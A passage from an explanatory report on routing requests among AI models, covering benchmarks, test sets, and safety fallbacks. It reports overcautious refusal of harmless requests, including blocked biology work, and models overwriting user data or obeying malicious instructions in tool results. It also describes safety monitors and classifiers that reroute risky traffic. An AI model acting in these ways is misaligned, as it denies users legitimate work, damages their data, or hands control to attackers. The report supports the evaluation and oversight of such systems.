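| 5 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The strong model helps most on prompts of medium difficulty, so a router with a limited budget scores best by sending it those prompts. In the commercial-router study, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the strong model got the second-hardest fifth of prompts than when it got the hardest fifth.

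Whether this is a fault depends on how useful a failed answer is. Paying more for a useless answer gains nothing, but an answer that scores 0 can still be nearly right and save an expert an hour. The study argues that users would want the more capable model to attempt the hardest prompts, but concedes that readers may reject this judgement. Operators can settle this for their own product by giving partial credit when they grade hard tasks.

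Difficulty is also hard to predict from a prompt. The same researchers trained a difficulty predictor, and ten times as much training data did not help it rank prompts within unfamiliar benchmarks. A more achievable improvement is to include easy and hard examples of every subject in the score matrix, then check what share of each group the router sends to each model. If it sends 95% of both easy and hard mathematics to the expensive model, it has learned to route by subject rather than difficulty.

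### Missing context

A message such as "Yes, go ahead" looks trivial by itself but may authorise the redesign of a whole software component. Lo's *Auto Router v1.97* describes how LiteLLM studied this problem with 5,600 calls to GPT-5.4 mini, which sorted requests into four tiers of difficulty. LiteLLM varied the number of earlier turns the model could see from none to ten, cutting each turn to 200 characters, and compared the model's choices with reference labels.

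The largest change came on 36 follow-up messages that made sense only with the earlier conversation. With no earlier turns, the classifier chose the reference tier 14% of the time. This rose to 47% with one earlier turn and 78% with two, then levelled off. Agreement also rose on more ordinary conversations, from 83.8% with no earlier turns to 91.9% with three.

The extra context itself cost little. The table shows the estimated cost per 1,000 requests with no earlier turns and with three, LiteLLM's current default.

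| Conversations | Classifier, no earlier turns | Classifier, three turns | Answers, no earlier turns | Answers, three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | $0.31 | $0.38 | $2.87 | $6.49 |
| MT-Bench second turns | $0.32 | $0.42 | $5.41 | $5.13 |
| ShareGPT conversations | $0.34 | $0.47 | $5.48 | $5.14 |

Reading more turns caused no measurable delay. But the cost of answering short replies more than doubled, because the router sent fewer of them to the cheapest model. On the other two sets, the context showed that some requests were easier than they looked, and the cost fell slightly.

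The study doesn't show that the answers improved, because LiteLLM never generated any. The study's reference labels are based on the assumption that a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves, and Lo acknowledges that this favours the result. The assumption is reasonable for "Yes, go ahead" after a vague proposal. But if a strong model has already written a detailed plan, a cheaper model may be able to carry it out. An operator would have to grade the finished work to find out.

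Too much conversation history can mislead a router, and so can too little. *SWRouter* (2026) calls these problems information confusion and information loss, respectively. Selecting only the most similar earlier turns can also fail. In the earlier example from *MultiTurnRoute*, "What should I eat?" shares few words with the discussion of COVID symptoms, so a similarity search may miss the connection.

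Some products deal with missing context by limiting when a conversation can switch models. LiteLLM used to keep a whole session on the model that answered its first turn, but it turned this off by default, partly because its classifier can now read earlier turns. TrueFoundry's AI gateway moves a conversation to a stronger model when a turn is harder, but doesn't move it back when a later turn is easier. This keeps a reply like "Yes, go ahead" on the stronger model, but one hard question can make the rest of a long conversation expensive.

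Context can also rule out a model. In *Auto-Router*, Lo gives the example of a trivial question asked 300,000 tokens into a coding session that is too long for a small model to read. A text-only model can't answer even an easy question about a screenshot. LiteLLM's router estimates the full length of a request, including fixed instructions and tool descriptions, before choosing a model. If the request won't fit, the router picks the cheapest tier that can handle it.

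### Long agent tasks

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and reading the results. Different models may handle different steps, and a model's score on single questions may not predict how well it works with the other models.

Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tested nine models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One model acted as the planner and could pass the question to a second model, the solver, which had search tools. They ran all 81 combinations of planner and solver on 199 questions.

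Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model on its own, but it scored only 31.7% as both planner and solver. The best combination, with Ministral 3 8B, one of the cheapest models, as planner and Opus as solver, scored 74.3%. All nine combinations with Opus as planner were among the worst eleven. Opus often answered from memory without using the search tools, and according to the logs, the solver was never called in seven of the nine combinations.

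The 43-point gap is far too large to be luck, even though the researchers picked the best of 81 combinations on the same questions. But it may depend on how they set up the agent. A firmer instruction to delegate might have made Opus a good planner.

The other tests are weaker evidence that roles interact. On MathQA, where one model answered and another criticised the answer, the best pair used Opus to answer. With Opus answering, changing the critic changed the score by at most 2.9 points. The remaining two tests used one model at a time, so they could not show any interaction. On one of them, the science exam GPQA Diamond, Opus scored highest, as its reputation would suggest.

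An operator building an agent should therefore score combinations of models, with one column in the score matrix for each. The number of columns grows quickly: nine models in three roles make 729 combinations. Hua and colleagues reduced the cost with a bandit method that gives more questions to the combination with the highest value of

average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions it has answered and a controls how much the method explores. After seeing 20% of the possible results, the method chose HotpotQA combinations that averaged 73.5%, close to the best possible 74.3%. Asking a strong language model to suggest combinations worked badly on HotpotQA, because the best choice was not the obvious one.

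Many routing benchmarks leave out the intermediate steps of an agent's work. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) notes that *LLMRouterBench* treats each of its 500 SWE-Bench software problems as a single prompt, with no agent. *LLMRouterBench*'s finding that Claude Sonnet 4 solved twice as many of these problems as GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about which model to use inside a coding agent.

Saved runs can't fill this gap. Some evaluators take the log of a finished agent run, replace one step with another model's saved output, and assume the rest would have stayed the same. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested that assumption by stopping live SWE-Bench runs partway, rebuilding the software environment, and letting a different model continue. Other copies continued with the original model, to show how much runs vary by chance. The replay method wrongly predicted every result that affected success.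 The similarity between its predicted code changes and the real ones was only 0.00 to 0.11.

Conversations have the same problem, because each reply influences what the user asks next. Choosing the model with the best immediate reply is enough only if the choice doesn't affect later messages. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* therefore trains a router to maximise the score of the whole conversation.

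Early steps can also reveal difficulty that the original request doesn't. *SWE-Router* (2026) explains that a description of a software bug often gives little indication of how hard the bug is to fix, while an agent's first few turns show how the files are organised, what errors occur and how far the agent has to search. A router can start with a cheap model and reconsider the choice after those turns. The operator then pays for some discarded work, as in a cascade, but the router has better evidence than the bug description alone.

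### Stakes

An easy task can have an expensive failure. Suppose an assistant has to copy an account number from an invoice. A strong model gets it right 99.5% of the time for 10 cents, and a weak one gets it right 98% of the time for 1 cent. If a wrong answer costs L dollars, the strong model is worth using when

0.015 × L > 0.09,

which means when L is more than $6. If a clerk will notice the mistake and fix it for $1, the weak model is the better choice. If the payment goes out automatically and each mistake costs $500, the strong model prevents an average loss of $7.50 for an extra 9 cents. The prompt and the models' scores are identical in both cases.

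The λ in the decision rule should therefore vary with the request. It is 1 per dollar for the checked invoice and 0.002 per dollar for the automatic payment. A router that uses one λ for all traffic treats both requests the same way.

Cloudflare's Auto Router tries to score the stakes of a request, but InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how it keeps track of them during a long agent session. For example, a user might ask an agent to remove duplicates from a live customer database, which is a high-stakes task. Forty steps later, the newest message may be only a list of record numbers, and the model's next job is to write the command that deletes those records. If the classifier judges only that message, it may rate the stakes as low just when a mistake would do the most damage.

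Cloudflare's published success rate counts harmless and disastrous failures equally, so it can't show whether the classifier gives high scores to the steps where an error would do the most damage. A useful test would have people estimate the damage an error would do at each step of some real agent sessions, then compare those estimates with the classifier's scores.

For the most serious cases, an operator can also use a fixed rule instead of a classifier. The rule can assign high stakes to any step where the available tools can send money, delete data or contact a customer. The router can then keep the highest stakes level reached until the task ends. The operator will sometimes pay for a strong model unnecessarily, but can check the rule without guessing how a classifier will label a message.

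### Contaminated and gamed benchmarks

Benchmark scores can also be too high. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. If a model has memorised a share m of the questions and has a true accuracy of θ on the rest, its expected score is

m + (1 − m)θ.

Suppose model A has memorised 20% of a public mathematics test and is right on 70% of new questions. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. Model B has memorised nothing and scores 74%, so it is 4 points better than A on new questions.

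Someone reading a leaderboard might treat A's 2-point lead as a tie, but a router that ignores cost and has no minimum margin sends every mathematics request to A. At 100,000 requests a month, that causes about 4,000 extra failures. Retesting both models on the same public questions won't reveal the problem, because A has memorized the answers.

An evaluator can check for memorisation by changing the numbers, names and wording in the questions, working out the new answers and testing every model again. If A's score falls by 6 points while similar models lose only 1, memorisation is a likely explanation. If every model's score falls by a similar amount, the new questions may just be harder.

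Selective submission, in which a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result, inflates scores even without memorisation. If ten versions are each right 80% of the time and their errors on 400 prompts are independent, the best score will average about 83%, an effect known as the winner's curse. A competitor that submits one equally good model will score about 80%, so a router trained on the published results will favour the developer that made more attempts. Developers can also tune a model to a leaderboard's format or its voters' tastes, which raises the score without improving the answers a particular company needs.

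Routers, too, score higher on tests that resemble their training data. In the test of six commercial routers, vLLM's came closest to the random mix, but it was also the only one that the researchers had fitted to their own training prompts, which came from the same benchmarks as the test. It may not do as well on a company's own requests.

### Building a private test set

A test set made from an operator's own requests addresses most of these gaps. Bradshaw (2026), in *Model Routing*, argues that a company should treat routing as a control with an owner and an evaluation set. The owner matters because someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer and keep the test up to date. A workable procedure is:

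1. **Sample real requests.** Take them at random from several weeks of logs, so that the set isn't limited to memorable complaints. Follow the company's privacy rules and remove personal details, replacing them consistently so that the task still makes sense.
2. **Keep the whole request.** Save the earlier turns, fixed instructions, attached files and tool descriptions. "Yes, go ahead" is useless as a test prompt without them.
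3. **Fill the gaps.** Label each request by subject, difficulty and the cost of an error. Add examples where a group is too small, especially easy requests in technical subjects and simple requests with high stakes.
4. **Write the grading rules before seeing the models' answers.** Use tests or known answers where possible and experts elsewhere, with partial credit for difficult work.
5. **Run agent tasks from start to finish.** Use a sandbox, and grade the final result for each combination of models.
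6. **Keep the answers private.** Store them separately from the prompts, and use model providers whose terms rule out training on the data. Reserve some as held-out prompts.

Adding rare cases to the test set changes the average, so the operator has to weight each group by its share of live traffic. Suppose hard requests are 10% of traffic but half of the test set, and a model correctly answers 95% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones. Its unweighted score is 72.5%, but its expected score on live traffic is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5%. The separate scores are useful for choosing a model for each group.

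A shadow evaluation can supply new test requests. LiteLLM's tool can sample requests from one team and run the same requests through several router settings, so differences in traffic don't distort the comparison. An expert can grade some of those answers and add the requests to the test set. Logs from one team may miss work that other teams do, and all logs miss requests from people who gave up on the product. Interviews with users can help to identify what the logs miss.

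The operator also needs to replace prompts in the set regularly, because a router repeatedly tuned against the same prompts will eventually fit their quirks. Replacing a quarter of the prompts every three months keeps most of the set available for comparison. Before removing any, the operator should run the current models on both the old and the new prompts. Otherwise, a harder batch of prompts could look like a decline in every model.

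## How averages hide less reliable and less safe answers

A good test set gives an operator a score for each model, but the people who use a routed product get a mixture of models. The product's failure rate on one kind of request is

F = Σₖ πₖfₖ,

where πₖ is model k's route share for that kind of request and fₖ is its failure rate on the requests it receives. Changing the router changes the route shares, so F can rise while every model stays the same. A low F can also hide one bad route.

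### GPT-5 at launch

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, gives separate results for the fast model and the reasoning model that ChatGPT's router chose between at the time. In one test, which used prompts about non-violent crime written to elicit forbidden content, OpenAI found that the fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and the reasoning model 0.5%. ChatGPT's failure rate on such prompts therefore depended on how often the router sent them to each model.

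| Share going to the reasoning model | Product's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

These shares are illustrative, not OpenAI's. In the last row, the product looks almost as safe as the reasoning model, but the 10% of requests that go to the fast model account for about 60% of the failures.

The failure rate on these prompts depends on the share of them that the router sends to each model, which can differ from the share for all traffic. If a router sends 30% of all requests to the reasoning model, applying that share to these prompts gives an estimated failure rate of 4.8%. But if it sends only 2% of these prompts there, because they look simple, the real rate is 6.5%.

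The models differed in reliability too. On the hardest questions in HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the fast model scored 25.5% and the reasoning model 46.2%. Switching to a smaller version of the reasoning model at a usage limit changed the kind of failure as well as the number. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model without web access was right 55% of the time and wrong 40%. Its smaller version was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, and gave no answer to the rest. An accuracy score measures the drop in correct answers but not the drop in wrong ones.

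The card reports mainly on each model separately, though OpenAI did test some of the finished product. For example, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways that malicious text in a connected service could take control of ChatGPT, and identified ten notable issues. These findings are useful for fixing faults, but they don't provide a failure rate for the mixture of models that users get.

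### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest. A developer could easily build a router that chooses among them. The table shows how often each model failed on three of the card's tests.

| Failure | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a user's data during a task | 17% | 19% | 27% |
| Unsafe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm | 14.4% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
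| Obeying malicious instructions in search or tool results | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |

OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose and ran the models without the safeguards that surround them in a product, so users should see far fewer failures. The differences between models still matter for routing. If a router sends 80% of requests to Sol and 20% to Luna, the failure rates are 19.0% for overwriting data and 13.4% for self-harm conversations. If it reverses those shares, the rates become 25.0% and 10.5%. The average of the two tests rises by only 1.5 points, from 16.2% to 17.7%, although overwriting data has become much more common and failures in self-harm conversations less common.

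Safeguards can also change with the route. OpenAI added new classifiers to Sol and Terra that monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer, but the card doesn't name Luna among the models that have them. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI fitted the safeguards to each model's abilities and a weaker model is less able to help with dangerous tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extra monitoring for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools in external deployments. An operator who routes an agent's work from Astra to a cheaper model should find out whether similar monitoring covers that model.

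A model's name may not tell users which version they are getting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the July card, says that ChatGPT's ordinary chats used new versions of Sol and Luna, while Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions under the same names. The new Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of OpenAI's three test sets. The new Luna matched this on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but made only about 30% fewer errors on the other two sets. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 10 errors on a set of everyday questions, Sol would make about 4 and Luna about 7. Sending more everyday questions to Luna instead of Sol would therefore add errors that a test of high-stakes questions would miss.

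### Why routers overlook these differences

Training a router on accuracy barely penalizes it for rare unsafe answers. If one request in 1,000 resembles the crime prompts in the GPT-5 test, sending all such requests to the fast model instead of the reasoning model raises the overall failure rate by 0.001 × 6.1, or about 0.006 percentage points. No ordinary test would detect that increase, and almost any saving would outweigh it. It would count as much as a 6-point loss of quality across all traffic only if each unsafe answer were weighted as 1,000 ordinary errors.

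Training a router on user satisfaction can make unsafe answers more common. Users who ask for forbidden help are pleased to get it and annoyed by a refusal, so the router may learn to send requests to the model that refuses less. OpenAI did not list safety among the signals used to train GPT-5's router, though the list may have been incomplete.

Dangerous requests can also look easy. In OpenAI's tests of Astra on self-harm and violence, the danger was typically clear only from the whole conversation. A router that reads only the latest message could send such a conversation to its cheapest model. People can also influence a router's choice by how they word a request, so an operator can't assume that dangerous requests will reach the safest model.

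The obvious response is to train the router on safety scores. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They trained routers on some categories of harm and tested them on others. In pools of two models, the router's average rate of harmful answers was 22.3%, compared with 23.0% for the single model that looked safest on the training categories. With all 44 models, the rates were 8.2% for the router and 11.3% for the single model.

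These are modest gains, and in more than four-fifths of the tests the router sent every new request to the model that the single-model baseline used, so it was mostly another way of picking one model. In the 44-model pool, the safest model for each new category gave no harmful answers, but it could only be identified with hindsight. Choosing in advance did 11.3 percentage points worse than choosing with hindsight on new categories, but only about 3 points worse on familiar ones. A model's safety record on familiar kinds of requests is thus a much weaker guide to its safety on unfamiliar kinds than to its safety on more of the same.

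Routing helps even less when the danger appears after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that a perfect router would reduce harm by at most 2 points on AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter malicious instructions in tool results.

### When requests reach the wrong server

Route shares matter inside a single model too, because a provider runs each model on many servers and some may be set up incorrectly. One of the faults that degraded Claude in 2025 sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September. The error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31.

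About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low average error rate can affect that many people. Someone who sends 50 messages, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 33% chance of at least one error. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. At the same average error rate, sticky routing concentrates the errors, so some users have whole conversations misrouted while others see no errors at all.

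The rate of misrouting also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouting would also have had a small effect on the average. If the failure rate were 20 percentage points higher for misrouted answers, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.16 points. Misrouting 16% would raise it by 3.2 points, which is still hard to distinguish from chance in a test of a few hundred prompts.

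### One open-weight model, many hosts

The companies that host an open-weight model don't all run it equally well. In an early comparison, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found surprising differences between hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (reported in Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) later compared 19 endpoints for the same model. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. (The paper's summary gives a larger gap, 12.5 points, than its table of results.) Six of the endpoints stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. On average, they scored 9 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the 13 full-precision endpoints. Quick multiple-choice tests showed no difference, so an operator who relied on such a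 test would have thought the two groups equally good.

Hosts can also introduce faults unrelated to precision. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in tests of several open models on GPQA-Diamond. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others had lower length limits than they advertised. In one case, Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so low, medium and high reasoning all performed the same. Epoch AI counted refused connections as wrong answers, so its scores don't separate overloaded servers from faulty ones. Both are failures for a user, but retrying may help only if the server was overloaded.

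Agents are especially vulnerable, because a badly formatted instruction to a tool can stop a task. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 1,286 tool calls through Moonshot's own service with no formatting errors. An engineer's first attempt to run it on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, was "broken". Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes widespread differences between its service and other hosts, and traces many of the early complaints to wrong settings. Moonshot competes with those hosts, but the independent tests also found differences between hosts.

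Routers that choose among hosts usually do so by price and speed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) estimates that this could cut the cost of the model Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with buying from its developer, but cautions that its data do not show the answers are equally good. If a router saves money by sending 30% of its mathematics requests to hosts that score 9 points lower, the average score falls by only 2.7 points, while users sent to those hosts get the full 9-point drop. A score matrix for open-weight models therefore needs a separate column for each combination of model and host.

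### Minimum scores for entering the pool

An operator can exclude any model or host that scores below a minimum for safety or reliability. The router then can't trade those qualities away for a lower price, however it was trained.

Proving that a model meets a strict minimum standard takes many prompts. If a model has no failures on n independent prompts, the operator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 0.5% therefore takes about 600 prompts without a failure for each type of harm. Published scores can help the operator shortlist models, but developers can make mistakes in their tests. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. A model's safety on familiar requests is also a weak guide to its safety on unfamiliar ones, so the operator should reserve some categories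 of harm for the final check and not use them to select a model.

Minimum scores can also leave the router with only one model. Suppose an operator requires each model to avoid overwriting data at least 80% of the time and to give safe replies about self-harm at least 90% of the time. In the GPT-5.6 results, Luna fails the first requirement and Sol fails the second, so only Terra remains. The operator could instead use Sol and Terra for coding and Terra and Luna for conversation, but then safety depends on sorting the requests correctly.

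Setting only a minimum safety score favours models that refuse too much. In the pool of 44 models, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If the median model refuses 5% of harmless requests, the safest one refuses about 8%, which is 3,100 more refusals per 100,000 harmless requests. The entry test should therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous and set a maximum refusal rate for them.

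The entry test for a host can compare its service with the developer's own. Kimi offers a set of checks that cover settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. Running them all took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 graphics-processor hours. That is manageable for a host but a lot of computing for a small customer, who might run only the tool-call check and the mathematics test.

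### Failure rates for each route

After release, the operator should report failures separately for each route, meaning each combination of model version, host and reasoning setting. A random sample of all traffic may include too few requests from rarely used routes to measure their failure rates well. If a route gets 2% of requests, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 from that route, and even if none of those 20 answers fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

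It is better to grade the same number of answers from every route, then weight each route's result by its share of requests to calculate the average. Grading 300 answers from each of three routes by hand, at two minutes an answer, takes 30 hours. If none of a route's 300 answers fail, its failure rate is probably below about 1%.

Selective feedback is a problem here too, since a route may have many failures only because it gets the hardest requests. Before moving those requests to another model, the operator should try that model on a sample of them.

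Publishing these figures would also show outsiders which route is weakest, and some would look for ways to reach it. A company could reasonably give the full breakdown to an auditor or a large customer and publish only the worst route's failure rate, without naming the route.

### Repeated runs

Two models that each score 90% can differ greatly in reliability, and only repeated runs can reveal the difference. One may answer the same 90% of prompts correctly every time. The other may have a 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly, so in five tries it would fail at least once on about 41% of prompts.

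This matters more for safety because a persistent user can keep trying until the model fails. OpenAI's repeated-attempt tests of Astra count the model as successful only if it stays safe in every attempt. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.5% per attempt would become 4.9% over ten attempts, and 6.6% would become about 50%. But attempts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so an operator has to measure the failure rate over repeated attempts directly.

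Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually average between 8 and 32 runs on a test like GPQA-Diamond, although it used only 4 to save money. Artificial Analysis runs that test 16 times on each host and reports the lowest, median and highest scores. At 3 cents an answer, 16 runs of its 198 questions cost about $95 for each host, or $950 for ten. No number of runs can show how a model will do on other kinds of request.

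### Testing the whole product

Failure rates measured on each model separately leave out much of what determines a user's answer, such as the router's choice, the safety classifiers, the product's fixed instructions and the switch to a smaller model at a usage limit. To include these, an evaluator has to send test conversations through the same interface that customers use. After its misrouting problem, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which can reveal a wrongly configured server.

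Rare failures are expensive to measure. For its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations, then checked those replies for violations. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 116,000 replies to expect ten such cases. At 3 cents each, the replies would cost about $3,500 before grading. OpenAI ran this simulation only on Sol. To test a routed product this way, an evaluator would have to let the router choose the model for each replayed conversation.

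Human testers can find problems that no one thought to measure, but the work takes many hours. OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 involved more than 400 outside testers and experts and over 5,000 hours of work, and only part of that work was on the finished product.

Testing a model and testing a product can also give different results. In simulated self-harm conversations, the August version of Sol gave safe replies 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tested the new model with live users. The product's safeguards may have caught the extra failures, or such conversations may have been too rare in the live test to reveal a difference. OpenAI said it would investigate. An operator with similar results shouldn't dismiss the failures in simulation because the live test found no increase.

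Repeating the full test whenever an engineer adjusts a threshold is impractical. The operator can first run the new router on the saved safety prompts without generating any answers, count how many prompts it sends to each route, and recalculate F from the failures already recorded for those prompts. If F rises for any type of harm, or a weak route gets a larger share of the prompts, the operator can run the full test before releasing the change.

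## Switching models for safety reasons, and telling the user

Some safety classifiers in a finished product stop bad answers and also trigger a safety fallback, which switches the model that writes the answer, regardless of which model the user chose.

The router sends a request to a less capable model if the answer could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If the user could come to harm, it chooses a model that handles such conversations more carefully.

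Whether a switch improves safety depends on the second model. If a router sends a hacking request to a weaker model, the user gets only the help that model can give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that Fable performs much like Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers send those tasks to Opus. Switching models for a distressed user helps only if the second model handles such conversations better. The strongest model may not, as GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm results showed.

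### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose a classifier puts the probability that a request is truly risky at p. Let H be the harm that switching prevents if the request is risky, and C the cost to the user if it isn't. Switching is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + H).

If a missed case is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should switch models whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 0.1%. That includes requests that are 99.8% likely to be harmless.

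Risky requests are also rare, so most alarms are false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The table shows how two imaginary classifiers would handle a million messages.

| Classifier | Real cases it catches | Harmless messages it flags | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
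|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 1% | 450 | 50 | 9,995 |
| Narrow | 60% | 0.1% | 300 | 200 | about 1,000 |

About 96% of the broad classifier's alarms are false, compared with 77% of the narrow one's. The narrow classifier spares about 9,000 people an unnecessary switch but misses 150 more people who may be in danger. The broad one is the better choice if a false alarm only means a slower or more formal reply, but the decision is harder if it means that a biologist can't use the product for work.

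### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

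Users noticed the switching later that month. In a forum complaint titled *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, one user reported choosing GPT-4o but getting replies labelled "GPT-5 used", often in emotional or creative conversations. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by an individual researcher, lex-au (2025), found that prompts meant for GPT-5 were going to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose their own model.

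Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That description is broader than acute distress. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Naming the model only on request is weak disclosure because the user has to suspect a switch before asking. The system also chose a model for each message, so the question "Which model are you?" could go to a different model from the one that wrote the previous reply.

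In October, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI (2025) said this model would respond more quickly. There was also evidence that it was more careful, as clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. But that comparison didn't test the router, so it doesn't show how many harmless conversations the router moved or how many dangerous ones it failed to move.

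OpenAI kept this safety switching when it ended other automatic switching to Thinking for Plus and Pro users in September 2026.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and suspected hacking

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic.

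Harmful requests were hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from someone planning to fix them or to exploit them. At first, the checks applied to accounts more than to individual requests, so flagged developers could lose access to the newer model for ordinary work too. They had to verify their identity to regain it. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

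The switching began when some versions of Codex could not yet notify users about it. On February 12, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt very different. They turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They suspected that the cybersecurity checks were the cause, and later wrote that the problem had come back even though they had completed an identity check.

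OpenAI first added notices to a test version of its command-line program and said its other Codex products would get them within days. It also asked users to report mistaken switches. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused the company of using "false triggers" to take the model away from people who already had it.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request that looks like cyber abuse. Users may see a message that a fallback model handled the request. People who do authorised security work can apply to the Daybreak programme, which reduces refusals but doesn't remove every safeguard. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which covers GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 models require Daybreak Red, which OpenAI says is open only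 to approved organisations.

Developers whose software uses OpenAI's models through its API instead risk an error and a temporary loss of access if their traffic looks suspicious, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If the developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after warnings and a human review. The error is disruptive, but developers can't mistake it for an answer from the model they requested.

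### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with fallbacks that users could see. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into another model, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal from Fable.

The best argument for switching to a fallback model instead of refusing is that users still get an answer after a false alarm. If someone asks Fable to explain a blood test and triggers a false alarm, the fallback model still gives an explanation, probably a good one. A system that refused would need to have fewer false alarms or it would annoy many more people.

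Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Biologists were affected more, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

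#### The August revision

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to an Opus model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

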